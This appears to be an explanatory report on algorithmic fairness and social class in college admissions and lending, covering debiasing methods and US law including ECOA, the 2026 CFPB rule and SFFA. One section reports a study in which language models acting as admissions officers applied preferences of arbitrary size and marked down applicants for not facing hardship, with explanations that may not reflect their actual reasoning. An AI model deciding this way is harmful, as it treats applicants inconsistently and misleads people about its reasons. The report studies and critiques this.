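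The 91.9% figure measures only agreement with the college's past decisions, whether or not those decisions were fair. The model was much better at predicting which applicants the college would reject than which it would admit, partly because it had no access to transcripts or recommendation letters. The researchers recommended showing staff only which pool an application fell into, not a probability for each applicant.

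### Why past decisions are hard to copy

A college has a limited number of places, so an applicant's chances depend on who else applies. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) shows why this is a problem for models that score each applicant separately.

Suppose a college wants to admit 200 first-generation students and 1,000 apply, so it admits 20% of them. The next year, after an outreach campaign, 2,000 equally qualified first-generation students apply, and the college admits 10%. Its policy has not changed, but a model trained on the first year would predict 400 first-generation admissions in the second year, when the college made only 200.

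One remedy is to rank all of this year's applicants by the model's score and admit from the top until the places run out. Dong and colleagues prove that this can reproduce a college's choices only if the college itself admits from a single ranking. Their counterexample is a school that fills half its places with the best English scores and half with the best maths scores. No single ranking can reproduce this school's choices, because a new applicant who is excellent at maths displaces the weakest mathematician, while one who is excellent at English displaces a different student.

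Some decisions are even more interdependent. A music department that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists might run out of cellists and give its two remaining places to bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department admits her and a violinist it had rejected instead of the two bassists, so one new application changes the result for three other people.

The researchers tested the theory on admissions to New York City high schools. Their models became less accurate as the applicant pool differed more from the training data, and the drop was larger for schools with more complicated rules. Colleges that try to build a socially mixed class are likely to have complicated rules, so a model may copy their decisions least reliably for the applicants they are trying to include.

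Colleges also change their policies. UCLA adopted holistic review in 2006 after protests about how few minority students it enrolled. According to *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, the minority share of admitted students rose by about 3 percentage points. But within every racial and ethnic group, admission rates fell for applicants with high SAT scores, low incomes and less-educated parents. A model trained on decisions from 2005 would have treated those applicants better than one trained on decisions from 2007.

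### England's exam grades in 2020

England used an algorithm to set grades nationwide in 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Most university offers there depend on A-levels, the exams pupils take at 18. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. For large classes, its algorithm used the ranking but not the predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade the class should receive, mainly from the school's results in earlier years, and assigned the grades in rank order.

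If nobody at a school had earned the top grade in chemistry for three years, the algorithm might have no top grade to give a brilliant chemistry pupil there, even if her teacher ranked her first. She would probably have received one at a school with a record of top grades.

For very small classes, Ofqual relied on teachers' predictions because it judged that there were too few past results to be reliable. These predictions were generous on the whole, so private schools, which tend to have smaller classes, benefited more from this exception.

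The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades from what teachers had predicted. By Ofqual's figures, the share of grades at C or above was about 10 percentage points below teachers' predictions for pupils in the lowest of three socioeconomic groups, and about 8 points below for those in the highest. Ofqual said that teachers tend to overestimate poorer pupils' grades by more, and that the final gap between rich and poor pupils was similar to those of previous years.

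Ofqual may have been right that, on average, its grading algorithm reproduced the usual gap between social groups, but the algorithm could still give an exceptional pupil a grade that reflected how earlier pupils at her school had done. Four days after the A-level results came out, the government dropped the algorithm and let pupils have the grades their teachers had given them.

### Training a model to conceal class

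A college can train a model to reduce the gap in its training data. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague tried this with applications to the computer science department at the University of California, Irvine. They had one set of 4,442 applications for fall 2021 and another of 26,243 covering fall 2018 to fall 2024, with about 140 pieces of information on each applicant. They trained the model to predict whether an applicant's final score from human readers would be high or low.

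They used a method called *adversarial debiasing*, which trains two programs against each other. For income, it works like this:

1. Train a classifier to predict the readers' scores.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and train a second program, the adversary, to guess from the classifier's output alone whether an applicant has a low income.
3. Retrain the classifier to make *E* − *λA* as small as possible, where *E* is its own error in predicting readers' scores, *A* is the adversary's error, and *λ* sets how much the adversary's error matters.
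4. After each pass through the data, compare the rates of favourable predictions for the two income groups. If the ratio between them is below a target, raise *λ*; if it is above, lower it.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a more detailed version of both programs.

The adversary can predict an applicant's income group only if the classifier tends to score the groups differently. Making the adversary fail therefore pushes the two groups' scores closer together.

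Suppose the classifier's error is 0.50 and the adversary's is 0.60. A change to the classifier would raise its error to 0.52 and the adversary's to 0.69. If *λ* is 0.20, the change raises the total from 0.380 to 0.382, so training does not adopt it. If *λ* is 0.25, the change lowers the total from 0.350 to 0.3475, so training adopts it. A higher *λ* allows a larger loss of accuracy in exchange for hiding income.

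Earlier versions of this method used a fixed *λ* that researchers had to find by trial and error. This version raises or lowers *λ* by 4% of the relative shortfall from the target. If the target ratio is 90% and the actual ratio is 60%, the shortfall is a third of the target, so *λ* goes up by about 0.013. This version also replaces the usual neural network with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which is built from adjustable curves that people can plot and inspect.

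On the smaller set of applications, debiasing changed the results a great deal. The ranges cover three training procedures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of favourable rates, by income (p%-rule) | 21–32% | 86–90% |
| Ratio of favourable rates, by first-generation status | 19–27% | 90–93% |
| Difference in favourable rates, by income | 23–29 points | 3–7 points |
| Difference in favourable rates, by first-generation status | 24–30 points | 4–8 points |

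Before debiasing, one income group received favourable predictions less than a third as often as the other. Neither measure shows which group received them less often, but it was presumably the low-income applicants. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague do not give the classifier's accuracy before debiasing, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, was lost in making this improvement.

They also compared their model with three existing debiasing methods. These are the results on the larger set, using the version of the new model that they judged best balanced:

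| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Ratio, income | Ratio, first-generation | Difference, first-generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 82.5% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 3.7 points |
| Adversarial debiasing with an ordinary network | 77.8% | 63.5% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 0.4 points |
| Exponentiated gradient | 79.1% | 64.5% | 98.0% | 88.8% | 1.8 points |
| ROAD | 78.4% | 82.0% | 97.7% | 93.3% | 1.4 points |

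The new model is the most accurate of the four. It looks fairest by the ratios but least fair by the difference, and the numbers cannot all be right. Under the paper's definitions, both fairness measures come from the same two rates:

difference = higher rate × (1 − ratio)

Because the higher rate cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 99.25%, the unrounded figure for income, allows a difference of at most 0.75 points, but the paper reports 3.2. For first-generation status, the ratio allows at most 0.3 points, but the paper reports 3.7. Several other results in the paper are inconsistent in the same way.

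Perhaps the researchers calculated the differences from average scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, or used different applicants for the two measures, but they do not explain it. Until someone does, the claim that the new model is fairer than the models it was compared with is weak. On the smaller dataset, some older methods were about as accurate and were fairer on both measures. The improvement after debiasing is more convincing because it is large on both measures.

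The method rewards the classifier for equal rates whether or not the readers' scores were fair. It also does not ensure that the strongest low-income applicants move up.

### Four language models as admissions officers

A general-purpose language model can recommend whom to admit without any training on a college's past decisions. Nghiem and colleagues tested how such models use information about social class by giving profiles of their 30,000 artificial applicants to four small open models from 2024: Gemma 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2 and Llama 3.1. Each profile listed grades, an SAT score, counts of activities, leadership roles and awards, the type of high school, a ZIP code, whether the applicant was first-generation, and whether they qualified for a fee waiver.

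The researchers asked each model to act as an admissions officer at 60 real colleges and answer only "admit" or "reject". They ran the test once with a general description of each college's selectivity and once with its exact acceptance rate, for a total of 4.8 million prompts. They then repeated about a tenth of the cases that used the general description, asking for a short explanation before the decision.

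Academic performance strongly affected admission. The researchers combined grades, test scores and activities into an index and divided applicants into fifths. When the models were given only the general description and output only a decision, moving up one fifth multiplied the odds of admission by 2.5 to 2.9. But the models admitted disadvantaged applicants clearly more often than others with the same level of performance. Llama rejected almost everyone unless it was required to explain its decisions, so it has no usable figures for decisions alone.

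| Odds ratio | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee waiver, decision only | 2.25 | 2.04 | 1.86 | – |
| Fee waiver, with explanation | 3.67 | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| First-generation, decision only | 1.89 | 5.75 | 10.30 | – |
| First-generation, with explanation | 1.38 | 3.54 | 7.22 | 3.38 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no preference. If an applicant who is not first-generation has a 20% chance of admission, or odds of one to four, an otherwise identical first-generation applicant would have a 32% chance with Gemma and a 72% chance with Qwen.

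The models relied much less on indirect signs of class. Each step up in ZIP-code income quintile raised the odds of admission by only 3% to 8%. Applicants from public high schools did slightly worse than those from private ones. A poor applicant who did not tick the first-generation or fee-waiver box would therefore get little help from these models, even if her address suggested that she was poor.

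### Whether explanations strengthened the preference

Nghiem and colleagues write in their abstract that asking for explanations amplifies the preference for disadvantaged applicants. Their regressions seem to show the opposite for first-generation status, because the odds ratio fell in all three models that allow a comparison. For fee waivers, the odds ratio rose in Gemma and Qwen and fell in Mistral.

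A separate language model labelled 60,000 of the explanations that the admissions models wrote. In about a third of them, the admissions models used disadvantage to excuse weak academic or extracurricular results. When asking for an explanation changed a rejection to an admission, the applicant was more often from a poorer background.

Odds ratios can also shrink while the gap in admission rates grows. Suppose a model admits 10% of first-generation applicants and 2% of others without giving explanations, then 30% and 12% when it gives them. The gap widens from 8 to 18 points, but the odds ratio falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Something like this could have happened with Qwen, which admitted slightly more people when it gave explanations. It is less likely for Gemma and Mistral, which admitted fewer.

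A third reason is that academic performance also lost influence in two of the models. In Mistral, the odds ratio for moving up one fifth in performance fell from 2.94 to 1.58. One way to allow for this is to ask how many fifths of academic performance would have the same effect as each label. The published odds ratios give these answers:

| Worth in fifths of academic performance | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
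|---|---|---|---|
| Fee waiver, decision only | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fee waiver, with explanation | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| First-generation, decision only | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| First-generation, with explanation | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

When the models explained their decisions, all three gave fee waivers more weight relative to academic performance. Mistral gave first-generation status much more relative weight, Qwen about the same and Gemma less. "Amplifies" therefore fits some of the results but is too simple for the study as a whole.

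The explanations may not reveal why a model made its decision, since a language model can write a plausible reason that had no effect on the result. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that models of other sizes and from other developers may behave differently. The study is therefore poor evidence about the far larger models available in late 2026, and a college would need to test the specific model it planned to use.

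It would also need to test complete applications, because the profiles contained no essays, and essays can reveal an applicant's income. Alvero and colleagues advised colleges not to rely on programs alone to judge applicants' writing. They saw more promise in using programs to warn human readers when their marks might reflect an applicant's background.

### Bias, context or both

Many admissions officers would say that the language models were right to favour first-generation applicants, because a good reader would also consider an applicant's background, just as a reader might give Elena credit for earning her grades at a school that offered little help.

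Some evidence suggests that context about applicants can make predictions more accurate. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a simulation based on a nationally representative sample of American teenagers. An algorithm that did not use applicants' race misranked Black students, because test scores and other high-school measures had a different relationship with college grades for Black and white students. Including race made it possible to admit substantially more minority students while keeping average grades the same. The same might be true of class, but that would need to be tested separately.

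Suppose low-income students with an SAT score of 1300 earn the same college grades as richer students with 1350. Adding 50 points to the low-income students' scores would then correct a prediction error. A college that added 150 points would be using the other 100 for another purpose, such as rewarding effort or spreading opportunity. It could have good reasons, and US law leaves colleges considerable freedom to favour poorer applicants, but the extra 100 points would not improve its predictions.

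Toutkoushian and colleagues found that first-generation students were less likely to graduate, so a model that predicts graduation can also work against disadvantaged students. Adding points for them despite the prediction requires a different justification, such as Roemer's argument about circumstances and effort.

Chetty and colleagues simulated a policy that gave low-income applicants with high academic ratings a smaller boost than legacies now receive. In the simulation, the policy increased economic diversity about as much as ending all three advantages of the rich would, and it raised the share of students who went on to very high incomes or prestigious employers. The simulation assumes that the policy would not change who applies, but it suggests that elite colleges turn away many poorer applicants who would do very well.

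That boost depended on strong academic ratings, and the researchers chose its size, whereas nobody chose the size of the language models' preferences. First-generation status had the same effect in Gemma as a rise of 0.6 quintiles in academic performance, compared with 2.6 quintiles in Qwen, so an applicant's prospects could depend on which model a college licensed. Giving Gemma a college's exact acceptance rate raised its odds ratio for fee waivers from 2.25 to 4.15, although the rate has no bearing on how much hardship should count.

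The models also penalized applicants for not having faced hardship. In about 46% of the labelled explanations for applicants who were not first-generation, the models counted that status against them. When the number of places is fixed, admitting more applicants from one group means admitting fewer from another, so a bonus for some applicants and a penalty for the rest can produce the same class. But an admissions reader who calls an applicant weaker because her mother has a degree is misusing context. Nghiem and colleagues likewise concluded that marking down strong applicants who had faced no hardship departs from the guidelines for holistic review.

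A preference for disadvantaged applicants can therefore be justified in principle and still be a bias in a particular model, if its size is accidental or changes with the wording of the prompt. A college could check for this by deciding in advance how much first-generation status should count, then running the same files through the model with only that status changed and comparing the effect with the intended weight. The test should include applicants from middle-income families. A nurse's daughter whose parents have degrees and earn $100,000 is neither low-income nor first-generation, but Chetty and colleagues found that her income group was the least likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college at a given test score.

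## How United States law reaches class without listing it

No federal statute lets applicants complain that a model treated them worse for being low-income or first-generation, so a college that tests how much weight its model gives to first-generation status does so voluntarily. American law still affects how lenders and colleges treat these applicants, but mostly through rules that lawmakers wrote for other purposes. Federal regulators weakened some of those rules in 2026.

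### What ECOA lists

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 at first banned discrimination only on the basis of sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added the other traits now on the list, along with protection for people who receive public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law, for example by disputing a credit report.

The public-assistance rule bars discrimination based on the source of an income, not its size. Suppose Rosa receives $1,900 a month in disability benefits and Tom earns $1,900 a month in a warehouse. A lender that accepts Tom but refuses Rosa because she is on benefits breaks the law. If the lender instead refuses everyone with an income below $2,500 a month, it treats Rosa and Tom alike, and neither can claim deliberate discrimination. The lender may also ask Rosa about her benefits to judge how much she will receive and how long they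 are likely to last.

ECOA does mention poor people in its exceptions. A nonprofit, for instance, may run a credit programme for "an economically disadvantaged class of persons" and turn away everyone else. Congress therefore allowed lenders to help poor people as a group without making poverty a prohibited basis for discrimination.

### How a race claim can help poorer applicants

A disparate impact claim can remove a rule that hurts poor people if the rule also disproportionately harms a group the law lists. For example, a lender with 8,000 white applicants and 2,000 Black applicants might refuse anyone whose college has a high cohort default rate on federal student loans.

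| | Applicants | Refused because of their college |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8,000 | 1,600 (20%) |
| Black | 2,000 | 800 (40%) |

The gap gives Black applicants the first part of a claim. If the lender cannot justify the rule, or could meet its needs in a less discriminatory way, it must change the rule. Two thirds of the people who benefit from the change are white, and many of them probably come from poorer families.

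Now suppose the lender refuses the same 2,400 people, but they make up 24% of each group. The rule does as much damage as before, but nobody has a claim based on race. The main weakness of relying on disparate impact to protect poorer applicants is that it helps them only where class overlaps with a trait on the list.

### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts took this route against Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) announced the settlement on July 10, 2025, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The details come from the settlement itself, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

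Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. Earnest's staff chose the inputs and weights they thought would predict default, and applicants with higher scores got better rates. Until September 13, 2017, one of the inputs was the cohort default rate of the applicant's college.

The state alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones, and that Earnest had therefore violated ECOA, and with it the Massachusetts law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It did not object that using the rate penalises applicants for having had low-income classmates. The settlement does not give the size of the racial gap, so readers cannot tell how strong this part of the case was.

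The state also criticised decisions made by Earnest's underwriters, who until 2018 could in practice override the model. A written policy listed five pages of factors but did not explain how to balance them. An underwriter could offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the model's score called for a higher rate. According to the state, applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. Earnest later built a model for new student loans, and the state alleged that the company had designed it at least partly to replicate those decisions.

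Other allegations had less to do with class. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card. The state also said that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that its compliance officer never received the written certifications that company policy required for new underwriting criteria.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the cohort default rate and a college's rank in any current or future model. It also has to test its underwriting models every year, keep each applicant's inputs and results for four years, and report regularly to the state.

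The ban on those two inputs protects every applicant, including a white borrower from a community college with a high default rate, although the state's case was not about people like her. But Earnest had dropped the cohort default rate from its refinancing model almost eight years earlier. The settlement also lets the company use other educational inputs, such as the type of degree, and does not require it to test for differences by income or parents' schooling. Another input could therefore have much the same effect on poorer borrowers without anyone noticing.

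### Reasons for a refusal

ECOA also requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. Every applicant has this right, so a low-income borrower can use it without showing that she belongs to a listed group.

Massachusetts alleged that some of Earnest's notices were wrong. Employees who declined an application chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational inputs that had lowered applicants' scores, and employees who could not find the real reason picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the applicant, but could not see how it had reached its decision.

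Giving an applicant the wrong reason for a rejection can harm her. If a lender rejects Ana because of her college but tells her that her credit history is too short, she may spend a year building a longer one and be rejected again. If she knew the real reason, she could look for a lender that ignores colleges.

However, requiring an accurate notice does not make the stated reason unlawful. A lender could truthfully tell Ana that her college's former students default too often. ECOA also generally requires no such notice when a borrower accepts a loan at a higher price, so the rule would not have helped the hypothetical Howard graduate whom Upstart offered a more expensive loan.

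### The Community Reinvestment Act

The Community Reinvestment Act, under which regulators examine banks' local lending, is the one major federal lending law that openly measures class. In its low- and moderate-income (LMI) category, low-income families have less than 50% of the area's median income, and moderate-income families have between 50% and 80%.

For larger banks, examiners look at lending, investment and services. In the lending test, they consider how many of a bank's loans go to low- and moderate-income borrowers and neighbourhoods, and compare this with the makeup of the area and with other lenders' loans. They give the bank a rating, which regulators take into account when the bank wants to merge or open a branch.

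This comparison is closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity, because it measures how many loans a group gets rather than how many of its creditworthy members the bank refused. A bank could earn a good rating while its model wrongly rejected careful savers, as long as it lent to enough other LMI people. It can also get some credit for loans to well-off borrowers in LMI neighbourhoods, such as a lawyer who buys a house there.

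The act gives a rejected applicant no right to sue, and it has no category for parents' education. It does not cover credit unions or independent mortgage companies. One industry group complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that writes Regulation B, that the bureau had used disparate impact to impose similar duties on those mortgage companies.

Regulators adopted a major revision of their rules under the act in 2023, but a federal court blocked it the next year. In July 2025, the regulators proposed returning to the 1995 framework.

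### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to lending. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22, reversed this. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test, and that lenders may consider any information ECOA and the regulation allow, provided they do not use it to discriminate on a listed ground. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) confirms that the change took effect on July 21.

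Under the one limit the CFPB kept, a neutral criterion is still illegal if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender "designed or applied" it to help or harm people with that trait. This covers a lender that picks colleges to avoid Black borrowers, but probably not one whose model gives weight to colleges merely because they predicted default in past data. The distinction matters more for machine-learning models than for scorecards that people write by hand, because a model can pick up a proxy without anyone intending it.

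The bureau's main argument rests on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under some other discrimination laws, and its leading cases pointed to phrases about consequences in those laws. The federal law on job discrimination bans practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase and forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed traits.

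The CFPB also objected that the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, had relied only on congressional committee reports. The CFPB worried that disparate impact might lead lenders to consider race when setting policies, or discourage them from trying new policies that would widen access to credit.

About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it. Critics replied that the Supreme Court had used "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact in 1971, a few years before Congress wrote ECOA. They also noted that ECOA requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which suggests that a violation can be unintentional. The CFPB answered that this requirement may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness.

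The critics have a better argument in the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgages. Like ECOA, it has no phrase about consequences, yet in 2015 the Supreme Court held that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB answers that the same section exempts property appraisers, and that this exemption would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, it says, protect lenders only from claims of deliberate unequal treatment. This difference is real, but the bureau also acknowledges that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it passed the original section, which makes the exemption weaker evidence of what the first drafters meant.

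The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) also cites legislative history, noting that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. A bill can fail for many reasons, so this proves little by itself. A 1976 Senate report is more direct evidence. It said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects" of a lender's practices. The CFPB does not deny that the report supports its opponents, but argues that a committee report cannot add what the statute leaves out.

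### What the change means for people on benefits

Despite the rule, the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims in mortgage lending for the groups it lists. Those groups include racial minorities and disabled people, but not people who receive public assistance.

A mortgage lender might require two years of wages from the same employer, which would shut out many people who live on benefits even if the lender did not intend to exclude them. Before July 2026, they could argue under Regulation B that the rule had an unjustified effect on them. The regulation now rules out that argument, and the Fair Housing Act helps only those who can bring the claim on another ground, such as disability. Protection for people who receive public assistance, the closest that federal lending law comes to protecting class, has therefore been weakened more than the protection for most other groups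 the law covers.

One of the critics, a consumer group, pointed out that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex but uses "because" for public assistance, and argued that the first phrase is broad enough to cover effects. If a court accepted that argument alone, benefit recipients might still be protected only from deliberate discrimination. The CFPB thinks the difference in wording is just grammar.

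Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had joined other agencies in ending disparate impact enforcement. Borrowers can still sue under ECOA and argue that the CFPB has misread the law, because courts have the final say on what a statute means.

### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They argue that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the bureau failed to justify abandoning a position it and its predecessor had held for fifty years. They also object to the process, including a 32-day comment period that ran over Thanksgiving, and say that the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, has no lawful authority to issue rules. The CFPB maintains that the number and detail of the comments show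 people had enough time to respond.

Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, companies that help lenders test for discrimination, say they have lost work because of the rule. If so, some lenders are already testing less. Those tests looked for differences by race and sex, not class, but they could still lead a lender to drop an input that also hurt poorer borrowers, as happened with the cohort default rate in Massachusetts.

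Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues. The last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027. According to the blog, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well decide that ECOA does not allow disparate impact claims.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second case in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes it as a challenge to the same parts of the rule. Lenders have to follow the rule until a court sets it aside.

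### Whether lenders may still favour low-income borrowers

The CFPB also changed the rules for *special purpose credit programmes*, which let lenders favour a group that has trouble getting credit. Without ECOA's exception for these programmes, a bank that offered special loans only to women would be discriminating by sex.

For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes. They may still use religion, marital status, age or public assistance, but they must have evidence that each borrower would otherwise have been refused credit because of that trait. They must also explain in writing why a programme that ignored the trait would not work. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) notes that the rules for government and nonprofit programmes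 did not change.

Lenders can still offer programmes based on income, because income level is not on ECOA's list of protected characteristics. For example, a bank that offers cheaper loans to people earning under $50,000 does not need an exception to the ban on discrimination.

| Group a for-profit lender wants to favour | Position under ECOA since July 21, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Women, or a racial group | Forbidden |
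| People on public assistance | Allowed only with evidence about each borrower |
| People with low incomes | Allowed, with no exception needed |
| People whose parents have no degree | Allowed, with no exception needed |

As a result, a bank can now help low-income people more easily than it can help people on benefits, although ECOA protects only the second group. Several commenters objected that the evidence requirement would in effect make a lender admit that it would otherwise break the law. To favour Rosa because she receives disability benefits, her bank would have to show that it would otherwise have refused her because of them, which ECOA forbids.

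A for-profit lender that wants formal special-purpose status for an income-based programme now has to meet stricter conditions. The old regulation covered people who probably would not get credit or would get it on worse terms, but the lender must now show that the people in the programme would not get credit at all. A programme for people the lender already lends to at high interest rates would no longer qualify, though the lender could still offer them a discount outside the special rules.

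The rule allows some credit products designed for people with thin credit files. The CFPB gives the example of a product for applicants who do not meet a lender's usual standards because they have little experience with credit or have borrowed from companies that do not report to credit bureaus.

The remaining legal risk is that someone will claim an income programme is a racial programme in disguise. A bank has a good defence if it sets one income limit everywhere, but a much weaker one if it offers the programme only in neighbourhoods it chose after checking which have the most Black residents. The CFPB also withdrew its guidance on special purpose programmes in June 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026), so lenders have less official advice about what the law allows.

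### What state law still covers

States can go further than federal regulators, and some are trying to. On December 15, 2025, New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule that covers home lending. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes the lenders' lawsuit against it. According to the suit, state officials have said that the rule covers minimum income requirements and the use of credit history, and that its provisions on automated decisions apply to lending.

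A rule about minimum-income requirements comes close to regulating class, but someone challenging a requirement would still have to show that it burdens a group protected by state law more than others. Showing that it excludes poor people would not be enough.

The mortgage lenders say the rule makes this too easy because a challenger can use national, state or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and does not have to show that the gap is large. They say the lender then has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. They argue that the safest response would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. Romero reported in September 2026 that no judge had ruled on these claims.

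The complaint about census figures has some merit. If a lender's applicants are much richer than the county as a whole, county figures could show a gap that does not exist among the people who applied. But data on a lender's own applicants can also be misleading, because people who know they will not meet a minimum income may never apply.

Consumer protection law gives states another option. In the Earnest case, Massachusetts argued partly that violating ECOA also violated state law, and the CFPB's new reading weakens that argument. But the state also alleged that using the cohort default rate was an unfair practice in its own right. An attorney general could make the second argument without ECOA, though how far a court would accept it for a group that no law protects is uncertain.

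Colorado tried a broader approach in 2024, with a law on AI systems used in important decisions, including those about loans and education. As first passed, it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined by traits such as race, age and disability, but not income or parents' schooling. Poorer people would have benefited more from a separate set of rights, which let anyone who lost out because of an AI system get an explanation, correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human. Lawmakers later postponed the start to June 30, 2026, and went on debating a narrower law, so the 2024 text may not reflect what a lender has to do now.

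### Class preferences after SFFA v. Harvard

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), usually called SFFA, the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted illegally by considering race in admissions. The ruling applies to public colleges and to private ones that take federal money.

It did not ban preferences based on class. Farid has no claim under federal discrimination law if a college gives Elena extra credit for attending a school with few advanced courses. Elena would have no claim either if the college favoured the children of its graduates. A college can therefore openly help disadvantaged applicants, but the law does not require it to.

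Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, discussed class preferences as an alternative to racial ones. He cited a simulation by an expert for the plaintiffs in which Harvard gave disadvantaged applicants half the boost it gave recruited athletes and ended its preferences for the children of donors, alumni and staff. Harvard's racial makeup stayed nearly the same in the simulation. Harvard had argued that the alternatives would require too many sacrifices in other areas.

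Chief Justice John Roberts warned colleges that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly." The warning complicates class preferences because Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely than white applicants to come from low-income families, so favoring poor applicants will usually raise the Black and Hispanic share of admitted students. The Court did not settle whether a college may favor poor applicants partly for that reason.

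### The Thomas Jefferson High School case

A dispute over admissions to a selective public high school in Virginia came close to answering that question. In 2020 the school board for Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology dropped the school's entrance exams and reserved places for the best students at each middle school. It also gave extra credit to applicants who qualified for free or reduced-price school meals, were learning English, had special educational needs or attended a school that had sent few students to Thomas Jefferson.

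Economically disadvantaged students' share of offers rose from under 1% to about a quarter, while Asian American students' share fell from 73% to 54%. A parents' group, the Coalition for TJ, sued, arguing that the board had chosen neutral rules in order to reduce the number of Asian American students.

A federal appeals court ruled for the board in 2023. It found that the policy had not disproportionately harmed Asian American students, who made up about 49% of applicants and 54% of those offered places. It also found no intent to discriminate against them.

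The parents objected that the court should have compared the new results with the old ones, when Asian American students had done much better. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct. The court's shows whether the group did worse than others under the new policy, and the parents' shows whether the change made the group's position worse. If a board really did adopt a rule to reduce one racial group's numbers, the fact that the group still does well would not be a very convincing defence.

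The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024, with Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissenting. That left the board's victory in place but did not make the appeals court's reasoning binding nationwide.

### Proxy guidance and the end of Landscape

In July 2025, the Justice Department issued stricter guidance for organisations that receive federal money. It warned them against using neutral criteria as substitutes for race, such as requiring applicants to describe obstacles they have overcome or aiming recruitment at particular places. The department accepted that a programme could serve low-income students, but said the organisation must apply it uniformly and not target particular areas or populations to achieve a racial result.

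On this view, whether a policy is legal can depend on why a college adopted it. Two colleges might each give 50 extra points to applicants whose families earn under $60,000. The first chose the policy because its students were overwhelmingly rich. The second tested ten measures of disadvantage and picked the one that admitted the most Black students. The points have the same effect at both colleges, but the second college's reasons could make its policy an illegal proxy for race.

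The guidance is not binding law, and its treatment of intent is open to challenge. Wanting a racially mixed class is different from wanting to harm a particular group, and the appeals court in the Virginia case treated the difference as important. But a college that depends on federal money may not want to be the one to challenge the guidance.

The possible penalties have grown too. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes how the Justice Department uses the False Claims Act against recipients of federal funds that allegedly discriminate while certifying that they follow civil rights law. A federal contractor agreed in April 2026 to pay $17 million in the first public settlement of this kind. According to the firm, the department has also argued that neutral admissions criteria operated as proxies for race.

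In September 2025 the College Board, which runs the SAT, withdrew a tool called Landscape. It had given admissions officers information about an applicant's high school and neighbourhood, such as typical family incomes, education levels and access to advanced courses. It did not include the applicant's race. The College Board cited changing federal and state policy on the use of demographic and geographic information.

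No court had ruled that Landscape was illegal. Without it, an admissions reader can still see Elena's grades but may not know how few advanced courses her school offered, unless the college gets that information elsewhere. A college could instead ask applicants directly about income and parents' schooling. These questions are easier to defend because they concern the applicant herself rather than the population of her neighborhood.

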